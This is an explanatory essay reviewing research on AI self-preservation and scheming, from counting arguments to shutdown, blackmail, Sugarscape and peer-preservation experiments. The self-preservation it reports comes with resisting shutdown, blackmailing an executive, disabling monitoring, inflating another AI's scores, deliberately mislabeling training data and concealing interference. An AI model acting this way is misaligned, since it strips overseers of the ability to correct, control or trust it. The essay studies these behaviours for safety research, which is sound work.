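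*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) rejects both versions by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. The essay describes a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every possible set of answers that gets those 992 right gets most of the other problems wrong. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, yet such networks learn to solve them. Researchers have produced networks that do fail in this way by rewarding them for failing on new examples, but ordinary training avoids such networks.

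The result of counting possible goals also depends on how one lists them. Every impersonal goal, such as "that there be more paperclips", has a self-regarding version, such as "that I make more paperclips". Someone who lists only things in the world will conclude that most schemers have impersonal goals. If they list both versions, they will conclude that half have self-regarding ones, but neither list contains any information about what training does.

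The addition example shows that networks tend to learn general patterns, but it is less clear that this tendency works against schemers, because a schemer follows the same long-term goal in training and after release rather than memorising separate answers. The essay gives a more direct reason to doubt that training produces schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. This makes scheming harder to learn but not impossible, since language models already respond correctly when a single "not" reverses an instruction.

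The essay also questions whether networks have goals that can be counted. It discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. It argues that the frog has no goal precise enough to settle this, and that goals are only summaries of behaviour. This view is largely compatible with the behavioural selection model, which uses motives to predict behaviour. But two summaries that fit the same past behaviour can predict different responses to a black dot that isn't a fly.

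### How dangerous a selfish AI would be

Redwood Research argued in May 2026 that fitness-seekers would in many ways be safer than schemers, because fitness-seekers' aims are often modest, different copies want different things, and developers will probably notice some early misbehaviour. If a model wants a high reward today, developers can very easily give it one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such wants to hunger, which is strong but now fairly cheap to satisfy. A well-fed person has little reason to steal food. Developers could similarly give an AI most of what it wanted as long as it appeared to cooperate.

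Redwood Research still sees serious dangers. A fitness-seeker does good work only where somebody might check it, so it could produce safety research that looks thorough but is badly wrong. Because it wants little, it is also easy to bribe. A single copy with an ambitious goal could promise the others high rewards in return for their help, and the promise would be credible because keeping it would take few resources. Even with a selfish, unambitious goal, a sufficiently powerful fitness-seeker might seize control, as a schemer would, to make sure that nobody ever took its reward away.

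### Reflection and culture

One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Its author agreed in 2026 that reflection might even be the dominant influence, and added that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection on our ancestors' behaviour. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy, for example, acts on ideas he learned from other people and gives up something that selection strongly favoured.

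AIs that share notes or memory could influence each other in a similar way. Redwood Research mentions a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and attributes this to a trait that spread through what the chatbot read. Ideas can spread this way without raising a training score.

A reward-seeker might have particular reason to reflect, because after its release it could find clear evidence that nobody was giving out rewards any more. It might then act as though it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or think about what it really wanted and reach an unexpected answer. Redwood Research suspects that long-term goals would tend to win in this process, because a model that cares only about the current episode has little reason to pass its goal on. A minor long-term goal, whether about the AI itself or about the world, could then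 direct most of what the AI did, even though it had made no difference to the training score.

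## What tests of trained models show

Researchers have put language models in situations where following an instruction would lead to their own shutdown or another model's. A model that resists may have survival as a goal in itself, as many people do, or may resist only to finish its work, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It may also be imitating stories in the human writing it was trained on. Boudry, Zador and LeCun doubt that AI systems have a survival drive, so they would expect models to comply unless something in the task or the instructions interfered.

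Since resistance alone can't identify the motive, the most useful experiments change one feature of the situation and check whether the resistance changes too.

| Change to the test | Wants survival for its own sake | Wants survival to finish a task | Imitates human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Still resists | Complies | Depends on what a character would do |
| Shutdown becomes permanent deletion | Resists more | Changes little | May resist more, as the story is more dramatic |
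| The model has read different stories about AI | Changes little | Changes little | Changes |

### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of creatures competing for food. Each agent lives on a grid, uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can look for food, reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but set no goal.

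In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. All the reported percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials in each condition.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o had been showing a genuine survival instinct, which weakened once the danger seemed unreal. But a model could also attack less because it was imitating a different kind of character. The original instructions already encouraged role-play by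 telling each agent who its parent and descendants were and asking for its "thoughts and feelings".

In another test, agents had to fetch treasure. In one version the route was safe, and in the other it crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both versions. The danger clearly affected how some models behaved, but this doesn't show that they valued survival for its own sake. An agent that wanted only the treasure would also stop if it expected to die on the way. Those that entered the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe route.

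### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a version with thirteen models. Each worked through a series of maths problems until a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

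When Palisade told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 percent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, August 2026), a review of such experiments, gives about 90 percent for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions. Palisade varied the wording and position of the instructions, so the 72 and 90 percent figures may come from different versions.

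In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
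| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The final condition is the most informative because it removed the conflict with the task without telling the models to comply. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist.

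The test with a threat of deletion is less decisive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat only to their clearest instructions, which could have outweighed a weak wish to survive. Chin reports that in Palisade's tests, models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models may have a mild preference for survival, but they think this set-up is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

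The models may also have misunderstood the situation. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

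A critic replying to their post argues that unclear instructions don't make the result harmless. The critic says that a model that stays on to finish its maths is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers answers that a goal that users give a model and can override is much less dangerous than one the model keeps from task to task. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks, so the two teams largely agree that this experiment is poor evidence for a survival drive.

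Chin mentions Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and programming causes the behaviour, because it rewards right answers and may teach models to work around obstacles. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which no model could do serious harm.

### Facing replacement

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails. In the scenario Chin describes, the model discovers that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to use blackmail made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

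Anthropic also tested models without the conflict over goals. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that their replacement had the same goals and would perform better. A model that cared only about its work should have accepted being replaced.

Even so, Anthropic suspected that a wish to survive was only part of the cause, combined with bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Some models wrote that the replacement might not really share their goals. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Some asserted that self-preservation was critical, or cited ethical rules that nobody had given them.

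Chin argues that models protect themselves because staying on helps them complete their tasks, not because they have a survival instinct. A 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, supports this. o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of runs when it had strongly worded instructions to pursue a goal, and in less than 1 percent when it didn't. Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in March 2026. Sabotage and scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the instructions didn't stress the importance of the goal, according to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Chin's explanation fits these results better than it fits Anthropic's test without a goal.

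A Quanta Magazine article argues that stories about an AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Citing the experiment's transcripts, it calls "wildly misleading" a widely repeated account of GPT-4 hiring a person online to solve a puzzle and lying about being a robot. Designers also shaped much of what happened in Anthropic's scenario by supplying a secret and a deadline and deliberately removing less harmful options. The scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often the model would try it in ordinary work.

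### Protecting other models

The closest test of group loyalty is whether a model will disobey its instructions to protect another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs such as grading another AI's work or managing the files that contained its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The models had no instructions to protect it, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating its scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the other AI had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly and call the shutdown unethical.

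Protecting another AI didn't help the models with their assigned job, so it is hard to explain as a means to completing it. The models protected trusted partners most, but they also protected AIs that had been uncooperative. This may be loyalty to AIs as a group, but that depends on whether the models would do the same for a human.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, made that comparison by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much they protected AIs and humans. The study could have missed a small difference, since it had only about 50 runs per condition, and losing a job isn't equivalent to being deleted. But if a model cared especially about other AIs, we would expect it to protect them more than humans, particularly when the AIs had more to lose.

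Kahn reports that the original researchers consider several explanations possible: role-play, patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training made too broad, and a real motive to preserve others. A broad concept of harm would explain both Claude's objections and the protection of human colleagues. Role-play could also explain both, since characters who stand by a friend often do well in stories.

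The presence of another AI also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew of another AI, but in only 1 percent when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other AI without a partner, which is a reason that a model trying to survive purely for its own sake wouldn't need.

### Tests of newer models

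Newer Claude models blackmail much less often, and Chin reports rates at or near zero on the original test. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which Gemini models did programming work in Google's own research code and had opportunities to pursue power or other useful means to a goal. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when instructions encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that when a scenario includes an imminent shutdown and no harmless options, models can misbehave because they are role-playing or following the instructions, and that they increasingly recognise such scenarios as tests.

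Other tests have found models protecting values instead of themselves. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused to help with surveillance of citizens or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

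When told that the correct label would discourage refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that labelling a refusal "compliant" would discourage refusals, the figure fell to 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so both models were evidently responding to how their answers would affect future models. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1 percent of cases when told that the correct label would discourage refusals, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

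Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve their goals fits this behavior better than a self-preservation drive does. Some judges described the model in training as a future version of themselves, but others objected to training any AI to obey harmful requests. The judges were also concerned about surveilled citizens, which loyalty to AIs doesn't explain.

In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a fictional experiment would remove certain internal patterns from a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected that this could stop the model from saying that it withdrew its consent. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered, but they nearly always told the researchers. In 12 runs Gemini remarked that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real work.

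These experiments cover models up to summer 2026, and later models may behave differently. In that time, one well-known form of self-protection declined in Claude models, while researchers discovered models protecting other AIs and values the models themselves preferred. The discoveries don't show that such behaviour is increasing, because researchers designed new scenarios to find it and didn't test earlier models on them.

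### What models inherit from human writing

A model could protect itself because it imitates people, or the fictional machines they write about, even if its own training never rewarded survival. Masumori and Ikegami think it more likely that the agents in their simulated world were imitating people.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude had turned to blackmail because safety training had mostly failed to cover situations in which it acted as an agent, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favored this explanation over the possibility that later training had encouraged the blackmail. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that it was partly continuing a story about some other AI instead of playing the character its developers had trained. The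 Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation".

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In their experiments, misbehaviour kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if the rewards in that training were causing the misbehaviour.

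Better stories about AI could improve a model's behaviour even if bad ones didn't cause the original problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause more directly by varying how much text about AI behaviour its models saw in pretraining. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models still learned from ordinary human writing, so the experiment can't show how much they absorbed people's own wish to live from it.

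Comparing a model at different stages of training can help separate what it inherits from what later rewards add. The replication of the tests on protecting other AIs did this with OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published versions from several stages. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour was 16.3 after the model learned from example conversations, 17.5 after training on preferences between answers, and 15.1 in the final version. Later training changed the form of the behaviour more than its amount. But the earliest version tested had already learned from human text, and the base model before it couldn't use the tools the test required.

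A clearer test would train agents from random weights, without human text, recordings or demonstrations, on tasks in a simulated world where somebody sometimes switches them off. Switched-off agents in one group would lose the reward they could still have earned, while those in the other group would receive it anyway. After training, each agent would finish a task and then get a chance to prevent its shutdown, with no reward left to earn. If only the agents trained to expect a loss resisted, training pressure would be the likely cause, since no agent had read about people or robots that wanted to live. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with tiny programs show that some training methods can favour cooperation with a future self without any human text.

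Researchers could also have the same agents choose whether to save a copy of themselves, an unrelated agent or a useful object. If the agents helped copies even when it earned no reward, that would be evidence of something like group loyalty. Agents letting themselves be switched off would be reassuring about more capable systems only if the agents understood what the switch did. Language models learn this from human writing, but an agent trained without text would have to learn it from experience.
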